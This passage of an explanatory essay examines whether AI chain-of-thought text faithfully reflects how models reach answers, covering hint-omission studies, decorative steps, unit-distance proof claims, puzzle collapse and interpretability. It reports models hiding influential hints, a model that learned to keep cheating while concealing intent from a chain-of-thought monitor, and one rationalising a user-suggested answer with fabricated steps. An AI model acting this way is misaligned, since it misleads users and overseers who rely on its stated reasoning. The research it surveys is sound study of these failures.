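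A model trained only on correct traces, the written steps before an answer, still sometimes gave correct answers with invalid traces. On loop-free mazes, 97.7% of the valid routes came with a fully valid trace. In a separate experiment with longer problems than the model had trained on, accuracy fell to 16.2% on the longest, and only about half of the valid routes had a valid trace. On mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

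These results show that a model can benefit from writing a trace whose meaning is unrelated to the problem, but not that every model uses its trace this way. A model trained on swapped traces learns that the trace doesn't help predict the route, so it can use the trace only as it would use dots. A model trained on correct traces might well rely on the content of its trace. Testing this would require altering a correct trace halfway through and checking whether the route changes to match.

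In a further experiment, swapping a small proportion of the traces lowered the model's accuracy, which recovered as the proportion approached 100%. This suggests that consistency matters more than relevance, perhaps because traces that are only sometimes relevant are harder to learn from than traces that never are. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from further training of a ready-made model with 8 billion parameters, but that model is still small, and it is hard to find out what it had already learned.

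### Steps that change nothing

Editing a chain after a model has written it tests more directly whether the text affects the answer. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023. They cut off the end of a chain or inserted a mistake, then had the model continue from the altered text. On difficult questions, accuracy fell sharply, and early mistakes reduced it the most. On easy questions, accuracy barely changed even when they removed the whole chain. The same model can therefore write chains in the same style whether or not its answers depend on them.

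Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, applied the idea to individual steps. For each step s, they made an altered copy s′ with slightly different numbers. They did the same to all the preceding steps C, which gave C′. They then made the model answer immediately and measured its probability of giving its original final answer, y. The score for a step is

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

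Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.96 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are wrong. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.20) = 0.105. The first drop is small, perhaps only because the intact earlier steps already contain the same information, so testing that case alone would miss the effect seen in the second.

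Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Decorative steps were mixed in with the others, and many were ordinary calculations.

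A step can have no effect on the answer and still be a true account of some reasoning. An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total hasn't changed her answer, but she has checked it, and would have changed it if the totals had differed. Zhao and colleagues also looked for this kind of checking. In some cases they put errors into the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. Unlike the accountant, the model didn't act on its check when there was an error to correct.

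The percentages are rough. The method alters only numbers, forces the model to answer early, and mostly concerns mathematics. A low score also doesn't show what did produce the answer. But the models are fairly recent and some are large, and even going by the lowest figure, a reader can't assume that a given line in the chain mattered.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

Researchers can edit a written chain of thought to test whether it helps a model answer. To test whether it describes what caused the answer, they need to know a cause in advance, so they add one to the prompt. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example by putting the correct option in the same position in every worked example. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

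Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the same idea with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the answer changed to the one the hint pointed to, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

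Young then ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one 10,276 times, and the share of chains that acknowledged them ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chains acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time but the supposed earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Model size made little difference.

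DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double Chen's figure. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Judging the same chains with a different automated method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. There is therefore no single figure for how faithful chains of thought are, even for one model.

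The variation matters because it changes how much a reader can infer when a chain doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a reader thinks a hint is 50% likely to have influenced an answer, and the model never mentions hints that had no influence. If the model mentions influential hints 25% of the time, then by the odds formula, a chain that doesn't mention the hint lowers the probability of influence only to 43%. If the model mentions them 89.9% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. A lender who finds no mention of an applicant's address in a chain therefore needs to know how often that model mentions influential exam hints, and whether the same rate holds for addresses. It may not, since Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

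Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer when the prompt contains no artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes ordinary questions on which models consistently favoured certain answers and justified them without mentioning the bias. It also reports chains of thought that used plainly illogical shortcuts to reach an answer. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but still did it.

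If a hint influenced the answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the text is an incomplete account of the cause. The text may still have affected the answer, because the hint could have led the model to write a bad argument for the suggested option, which then led it to choose that option. The table includes an example of this, in which an address makes the model write that the application fails.

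Training can make the omissions worse. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that made models exploit hints more, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Brauer and colleagues describe a related 2025 result from Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which a model trained heavily to satisfy a monitor that read its chains could learn to keep cheating on its tasks while writing chains that hid its intent. A chain that shows fewer signs of cheating after training may therefore be less reliable evidence of what the model did.

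Users often see even less than the researchers do. With a simple keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but final answers are short and might omit the hint for that reason alone. Quanta Magazine reports that the chain of thought OpenAI released for its solution to the unit distance problem was a summary that two human experts had produced with help from another OpenAI model.

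### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Even if a chain contains everything relevant, a reader still has to work out which parts led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this, using 80 native English speakers with degrees. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had produced the chains while solving simple school mathematics problems. For a given sentence in a chain, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change what the model wrote at that point.

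One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that led the model to write it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would probably pick the one that gives the length of a sprint. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model instead wrote about what it should find first.

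Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. They did no better if they had a scientific background, used AI often or spent longer on a question. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right about 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought and 20.9% on Qwen's, so the difficulty depends on the model.

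The experiment shows that readers can't easily tell what prompted a sentence in a chain of thought, but it doesn't directly test whether they can tell what supported the conclusion. Removing "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but both models always solved these problems, and there is no sign that the removal would have changed the answer. The method also can't test the sentence immediately before the marked one, which is often where a reader would expect the connection to be. Nor did the experiment include a comparison with people's own rough working. If somebody thinking aloud says "each sprint is 60 metres", it might be just as hard to guess which earlier remark prompted her to say it.

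### Stored state instead of a story

In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be useful and still mislead a reader because it stores the state of an unfinished computation, much like the words on the forgetful person's whiteboard. The text has to make the next step possible, but it needn't record how the model did the last one.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. Starting from C₀ = 1, each number depends on all the earlier ones:

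Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

A program that writes down each number as it goes will produce 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the first five numbers to get the sixth, because

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

But nobody could learn this method from the list alone. The program did the multiplications and additions between one number and the next without writing them down. Another program might work out two numbers at a time and write only every second one.

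The numbers might not mean what they appear to. A program could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads, which would give 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would work just as well, but anyone who read the numbers literally would get every one wrong. Levy and colleagues think a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" could also be code for something else.

This account explains how the text can help cause an answer without describing the cause, and why deleting a line can affect the answer even when the line contains nothing a reader would call a reason. It fits rows of dots less well, since they store nothing except their own length. Levy and colleagues allow for them by saying that every extra token adds a little computing capacity, whatever its content.

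The account is hard to test, however, because it is compatible with stored states that use ordinary meanings and with ones that use a private code. Levy and colleagues do not settle which is more common, but they suggest that training on human writing might push models towards ordinary meanings, because an elaborate code would look unlike anything in the training text. Brauer and colleagues' findings on the equations fit that suggestion, since a model that wrote "y = 12" while using some other number would have produced a different pattern.

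If the state does use ordinary meanings, it is worth reading even though it doesn't describe how the answer was reached. Someone who sees 1, 1, 2, 7 in place of 1, 1, 2, 5 knows where a calculation went wrong without knowing how the program multiplies. Scott Emmons and colleagues made a related argument in 2025, which Brauer and colleagues summarise as saying that models struggle to hide what they are doing from someone who reads the chain when they need the chain to do the task. The information needed for the task has to be somewhere in the text. The argument is less reassuring for simple tasks, where a model can reach its answer before writing the chain.

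A model may perform worse if its chain of thought must also serve as an explanation, because the most efficient way for it to store its progress might be repetitive, out of order or unreadable. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language may be a mild example. It made R1's chains more readable but its answers slightly less accurate.

### People misreport their reasons too

People also give explanations that leave out what influenced their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the rightmost pair and only 12% the leftmost. When the experimenters asked for reasons, the shoppers talked about the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

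Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will also defend choices they didn't make, an effect called choice blindness. They asked 120 people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained the choice as their own, sometimes by praising a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had picked lacked.

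A shopper who gives the wrong reason for choosing a pair of stockings can still work out her tax bill, so failing to report a cause doesn't show that someone can't reason. The same must apply to a model that leaves a hint it used out of its chain of thought. But the fact that people and models make the same kind of mistake isn't evidence that models reason. We have other grounds for thinking that people do, and this similarity doesn't extend those grounds to models.

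The comparison is also between different kinds of text, because the shoppers explained their choices afterwards, while a chain of thought comes before the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues make this distinction, and say that human explanations after the fact are meant to teach or persuade and may reveal little about how the person decided. Rough working is a closer human equivalent of a chain of thought. If an accountant writes in her notes that 7 × 8 is 54 and her total is 2 too low, we can see the cause of the error in the notes, because she used them to reach the total. Amii goes further and says that when people think aloud, we can usually assume that their words match their thoughts. That seems reasonable for sums, but less so for why somebody preferred a face or disliked an address.

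The percentages for people and models don't show which is more honest, because in both cases the experimenters chose situations likely to produce misreports. Models are clearly easier to test, since a bank can run the same application through a model a thousand times with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer will remember the file.

### A test that would settle it

How widely the evidence applies depends on the models tested. The original experiment with dots and the main maze experiments used tiny models trained for the purpose, so they show what can happen but not how often. The models Turpin and Lanham tested date from 2023, and Chen's from early 2025. Later work by Brauer, Young and Zhao and their colleagues covered much larger and newer open models and found the same general problems, though at widely varying rates. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative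 results, especially from small open models, may not hold for the newest commercial ones. Outsiders can't check this without the raw chains of thought.

Somebody with access could settle the matter for a particular model and a particular kind of decision by changing both the application and the chain. For the loan, that would mean four comparisons:

1. Change the payments in the application from 46% of income to 35%. If the chain is right about the cause, the model should now approve, and the chain should give the new figure.
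2. Change only the address. If the decision changes and the chain doesn't mention the address, the chain has left out a cause.
3. Leave the application at 46% but edit the chain to say 35%. If the decision changes to an approval, the model was relying on what the chain said. If the model instead goes back to the application and corrects the figure, that is informative too.
4. Replace the chain with dots, or with the chain from another application. If the decisions stay just as accurate, the model didn't need the meaning of the text.

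The first two comparisons test whether the chain describes the cause of the decision, and the other two test whether it helps. A model could do well on one pair and badly on the other. For example, if the chain always tracks the changes in the application but editing it makes no difference, it is an accurate report of a decision the model had already made. Each comparison needs many applications, and the second needs many details besides the address, because a cause that nobody thinks to vary will go unnoticed. Developers shouldn't train the model on the test, since it might learn to write chains that pass while hiding what it does, as Baker and colleagues found.

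Some of this uncertainty goes away if the model writes a formal trace and a separate program runs it to produce the answer, because the trace must then have caused the answer. *Beyond Rationalization*, a position paper about logical problems, proposes comparing such traces with direct answers and ordinary chains of thought. This works only for questions that can be stated formally, and the model must still translate the question into formal terms. If it translates a loan file into "payments = 46%, limit = 40%", an address could still have affected what it included. But the translation is short, and a clerk can check it against the file.

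## What correct answers and internal computation show

A correct answer to a question that nobody has answered before is stronger evidence of reasoning than good writing is, because a model can't copy an answer that isn't in its training text. Anyone who distrusts style can instead check whether the model solves new problems and examine how it computes its answers.

### The unit distance problem

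In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Larger grids can give more pairs if the points are closer together. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with points spaced 1/5 apart. Away from the edges, each point has four others at distance 1 along its row and column, and eight more on diagonals, because 3² + 4² = 5².

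Erdős chose the spacing carefully and got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and for 80 years most experts agreed.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed number ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. The proof gave no value for ε, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that it could be 0.014. For a set of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points, this exponent gives 10¹⁴ times as many pairs as points.

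The construction starts from Erdős's grid and changes it in several ways:

1. Treat each grid point as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into factors of this kind, as 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Combining such factors in different ways gives many points at the same distance from the centre.
2. Replace these numbers with a larger number system, called a number field, whose "whole numbers" form a grid in a space with many dimensions.
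3. Keep the ordinary primes fixed and let the number field grow. In suitable fields, those primes split into more and more factors, which give more and more differences of length exactly 1.
4. Use work by Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s to show that there is an endless sequence of suitable fields in which the grid never becomes too sparse.
5. Cut a bounded piece out of the high-dimensional grid and flatten it onto the plane.

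OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no extra software guiding its search for a proof. OpenAI staff were trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checked the proof and published a shorter version. They say the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model.

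Later attempts showed that the original success was not a fluke. OpenAI ran its models on the problem repeatedly, and according to Understanding AI, the unreleased model succeeded in about half of its attempts when it could write the most text. Understanding AI also reports that a Michigan mathematician got GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that reached the same central idea over 15 rounds without internet access. Its developers already knew that a counterexample existed, which may have influenced how they set the task.

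### Bubeck's account and Kambhampati's

OpenAI released an abridged and rewritten chain of thought. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported at the time that no outside expert had seen the original. The edited version includes a remark that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous complexity, and the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, one of the nine checkers, says that most of the text is a search for a counterexample instead of a proof. He describes the model as going through ideas quickly, then working methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial one.

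That looks like a mathematician's working, but people edited it and may have supplied some of its order. Timothy Gowers, another of the checkers, also says that much of the "actual thought" may happen behind each step of the chain.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks the model reasons as a person would. When Quanta Magazine asked whether a proof-checking program had helped, he answered that people don't use one when they reason. But he told Scientific American that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician."

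Subbarao Kambhampati also admires the result, but he thinks approximate retrieval can explain such successes. In mathematics and programming, automatic rewards for correct answers give a model many good examples to combine into a plausible solution.

The two men could be describing the same process. The model may have retrieved something, but it couldn't have retrieved the answer to the unit distance problem, since nobody has found a published solution. GPT-5 did retrieve answers in a case from the previous year. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* recounts how Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had actually found existing solutions in published papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about.

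The necessary methods were already known, however. Mathematicians had used infinite sequences of number fields to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to control the way primes split in them. Alon and colleagues found these and other close precedents, which the model's paper did not properly cite. The Mathematical Association of America's essay on the problem attributes the success to working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and persisting with known methods until one worked.

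Persistence with known methods may explain less than it seems to. Sawin points out that the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number field and take more and more points from it. Every choice of field gives the same bound, so the results give no reason to try a sequence of growing fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size and did not find one. He had considered letting the size grow, but described this as a "very scary dynamic" that takes a long time to work through and often fails.

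The model's proof also isn't the neatest available from the literature. It controlled how many primes split at once, where a single prime would have been enough, and for reasons the checkers couldn't determine, it used a type of field they found slightly more awkward. A system copying a finished argument from a textbook would be less likely to make these choices.

Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from what is already known. Suppose k bits of hints would let an expert reconstruct it in time t. The difficulty is then roughly

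2ᵏ + t

because anyone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible sequences of them. A 20-bit hint takes about a million guesses, which a machine might afford, but a 100-bit hint takes about 10³⁰, which it couldn't. For this proof the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use fields of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence is fairly short.

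If he is right, patient search could have supplied the hints. But the measure also includes t, the time an expert needs to turn the hints into a proof. Something in the model did that part too, and it had to select which of many ideas was worth pursuing. The pieces came from different fields and had to meet conditions that no earlier paper had combined for this purpose. Kambhampati can call this stitching, but fitting such pieces together is much of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

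The essayist vzocca takes a harsher view in *A Discovery by Accident?*, accepting the proof but regarding it as the product of "truth-blind generation". Blind generation can succeed if there are enough attempts and somebody keeps only the good ones. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the checkers, warns that one published success doesn't show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong. The same question arises about ten further OpenAI results with machine-checkable proofs, which Willison (2026) reported in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison notes that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

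Selection can't fully explain correct answers, though. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and a system that only produces plausible steps gets each one right 95% of the time (an invented figure). It would get every step right about once in 29,000 attempts. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts must either get each step right about 99.7% of the time or find and repair its mistakes. Both require something that responds to whether a step follows, not only to how it sounds.

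### What a proof checker certifies

The nine mathematicians checked the argument by reading it. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs mechanically. Someone writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, explains that users have to trust only a small core program, and that other programs can check the same proof independently.

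In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a later model to write a complete Lean proof of the counterexample that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. A mathematician quoted on the link blog skybrian calls the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", but the proof is correct. Polish doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof, so Lean is a useful check for readers who are easily impressed by polished writing.

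Lean verifies that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what they intended. Lean can't verify how anyone found the proof, so a proof would pass whether it came from hard thinking, a library, or a program trying every possible string of symbols.

Checking a proof does not require understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about one of his theorems, challenged others to check it by computer. According to de Moura, the team that did so verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it.

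A checked proof shows that a chain of valid steps exists. It takes a further inference to conclude that the model went through those steps because each supported the next. This inference is strong when the proof is long and new, because the model is very unlikely to have arrived at it another way. It is weak when the proof is short or well known.

Checking a loan refusal with a program shows little about the reasoning behind it. The program could confirm that 46% is more than 40% and that the lender's rule therefore requires a refusal, but the officer's dishonest letter would pass this check as easily as an honest one.

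### Seven hundred manuscripts and a wrong sign

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fell into 372 groups of results and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore released results for roughly one problem in eleven, though some were only partial progress. Wood had found this kind of figure missing in May.

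Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One manuscript contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and two others relied on the faulty construction. According to the same article, OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said he expected people to find more errors.

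All 722 manuscripts looked like finished mathematics on the day of release, so a reader couldn't have picked out the bad ones by how well they read. A wrong sign doesn't affect the grammar or the layout, and the sentence that contains it can be worded as confidently as those around it. The two dependent papers are an even clearer case, because their results would have lacked support even if every step in them had been valid.

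The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because nobody could have checked hundreds of research papers in a day. They also don't show that the model failed to reason. Mathematicians make sign errors too, and a process that gets nearly everything right but drops a minus sign looks more like faulty reasoning than no reasoning at all.

### Longer puzzles

A model that solves new problems may have learned a method or a large collection of special cases. One way to find out which is to make the problem longer while keeping the method the same. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, but the rule for choosing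 the next move is the same for any N.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less before answering, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not an 11-move puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river. The Apple team suggested that the river puzzle is rare online at that size, so the model might have memorised fewer examples of it. If so, familiarity affected accuracy more than the number of moves did, as one would expect if the model was retrieving solutions.

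Critics found problems with the test's design. Alex Lawsen pointed out that a full solution to the 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, and that models sometimes cut the list short with a note about saving space. He also noted that some of the larger river puzzles have no solution, yet the test marked models wrong for not solving them. When he asked for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, models wrote a correct one.

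The program is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could easily have memorised the solution. The objection about the river stands, because when Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 using only solvable versions, models handled more than 100 pairs of people. But models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, so lack of space wasn't the whole explanation.

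Part of the collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle comes from the length of the solution. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant chance of error on each move produces a sharp drop in accuracy as disks are added.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no slip at 99.9% accuracy per move | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
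| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | practically zero |

A person with pencil and paper would show a similar curve, though she would probably notice some of her slips. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested whether accumulated slips were the problem. They gave a small model the strategy and asked it for one move at a time, with repeated votes on each move. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. So the model could apply the strategy at any point in the puzzle, but couldn't be relied on to do so a thousand times in a row.

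Slips alone don't explain why models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. The training quirk that Bubeck blames for the collapse might explain it, but Quanta reports no new measurements showing that newer models lack this quirk. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory found results similar to Apple's, told the magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not one calls that reasoning. That is surely right for anyone who depends on the output, but many people would also fail if reliability were the test of reasoning.

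### Shortcuts in picture puzzles

A model can also solve a problem by a method that only happens to work. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle centres on a simple idea, such as one shape being inside another. It shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked models to state the rule in words as well as produce the new grid.

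When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did. Many of these rules relied on what Mitchell's group calls surface-level shortcuts, such as the numbers that encode the colours. Such rules gave the right grid for that puzzle but would fail if its colours changed. When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy dropped sharply, though they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the rules when the grids are text and underestimate it when they are pictures.

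The finding relies on the models' own descriptions, which may not reflect how they reached their answers, so changing the puzzle is a better check. If a model used the colour codes, swapping them while leaving the shapes alone should change its answer.

### Correct answers with broken reasons

Anyone who understands why an argument works should notice when it stops working. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice by giving them mathematics solutions that ended in the correct answer but had an obvious flaw. Some solutions had steps out of order or lacked an essential step. Others were circular or used a fact that had been removed from the problem.

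In one problem, Jake is watching a 52-hour show, and the task is to find how many hours are left for Friday. The flawed solution starts by adding 22 hours and 11 hours, and only later shows where those numbers come from. GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself and got 19, the same answer as the flawed solution. It called the order of the steps "not ideal" but gave the solution full marks.

| | Solving the problems | Spotting the flaw when the answer is right |
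|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | at least 94.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | at least 94.7% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at least 94.7% | 78.6% |
| 195 people | 80.8% | 74.5% |

On average, the models recognised 95.8% of flawed solutions that also had the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that models tend to check the answer and, if it is correct, accept the reasoning. They call this answer confirmation bias. Some models flagged a step as odd and then produced a made-up justification for it.

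The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The people worked only on simpler problems, while the models' scores include harder ones, on which the models did worse. People also scored close to chance when a step was missing. It is debatable whether steps in the wrong order make an argument invalid or only badly presented, although the models had instructions to mark them down. Still, GPT-5.4 accepted about half of the flawed solutions, though it could solve nearly all of the problems.

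This result shows that a model can reach conclusions by a process that works and still be poor at judging whether someone else's premises support their conclusion, though the two abilities usually go together in people. The philosophers require a reasoner to take her premises to support her conclusion. Failing to notice when premises don't support a conclusion is evidence that the model didn't meet this requirement, at least during the grading. The same weakness matters when a lender has one model review refusal letters written by another, because the reviewer may work out that a refusal was correct and approve whatever reasons came with it.

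### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

In all of these tests, researchers infer the process from the model's answers. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which they looked for the process directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that mean little individually, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model using *features*, components that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to a recognisable idea. They could then diagram which features activated which others for a given prompt. Because the diagram describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, Claude. They tested it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Claude.

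In one prompt, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It produced "Austin" without writing any steps. It might have stored a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin, or it might have used two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then the capital of Texas as Austin. In the diagram, the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" probable.

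The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a different prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople". The prompt still mentioned Dallas each time. A direct association between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento, so the model must have a route that represents the state and then looks up its capital.

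The evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step is about as clear as such evidence gets. Changing that step also changes the answer to the one that would then be correct. Texas appears nowhere in the prompt, and the same study found features for ideas such as smallness that were active in English, French and Chinese. Both findings make it harder to argue that a model's internal states represent only the words in the prompt.

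The model still recalled both facts, but combining them resembles a very short inference. The diagram also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route. Recall and reasoning were both contributing to the same word, so there is no simple way to say which one produced it.

### A sum and its explanation

The same study traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total at around 92. Another worked only on the last digits and in effect stored the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

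When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, its reply described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation was fluent and correct as arithmetic, but nothing in the diagram corresponded to carrying. The reply described how people say they add instead of the model's own computation.

The features behind the model's memorised table of last digits were also active when it predicted the end of a time interval in a table of measurements, and when it worked out the year of a journal volume from the journal's founding date. Neither text contained a written sum. Using a memorised fact wherever it applies is more than completing a familiar string, and people who add in their heads also rely on memorised sums.

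In another example, the model rationalised an answer it had been given. The researchers asked for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down, which is too hard for the model to compute without tools, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to 4, but internally it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the diagram showed the model working out the root. The two written solutions looked equally good, and only the internal evidence distinguished them.

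These examples show what can happen in one model, and the researchers chose them partly because they were intelligible. They said the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Working out what happened on a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours.

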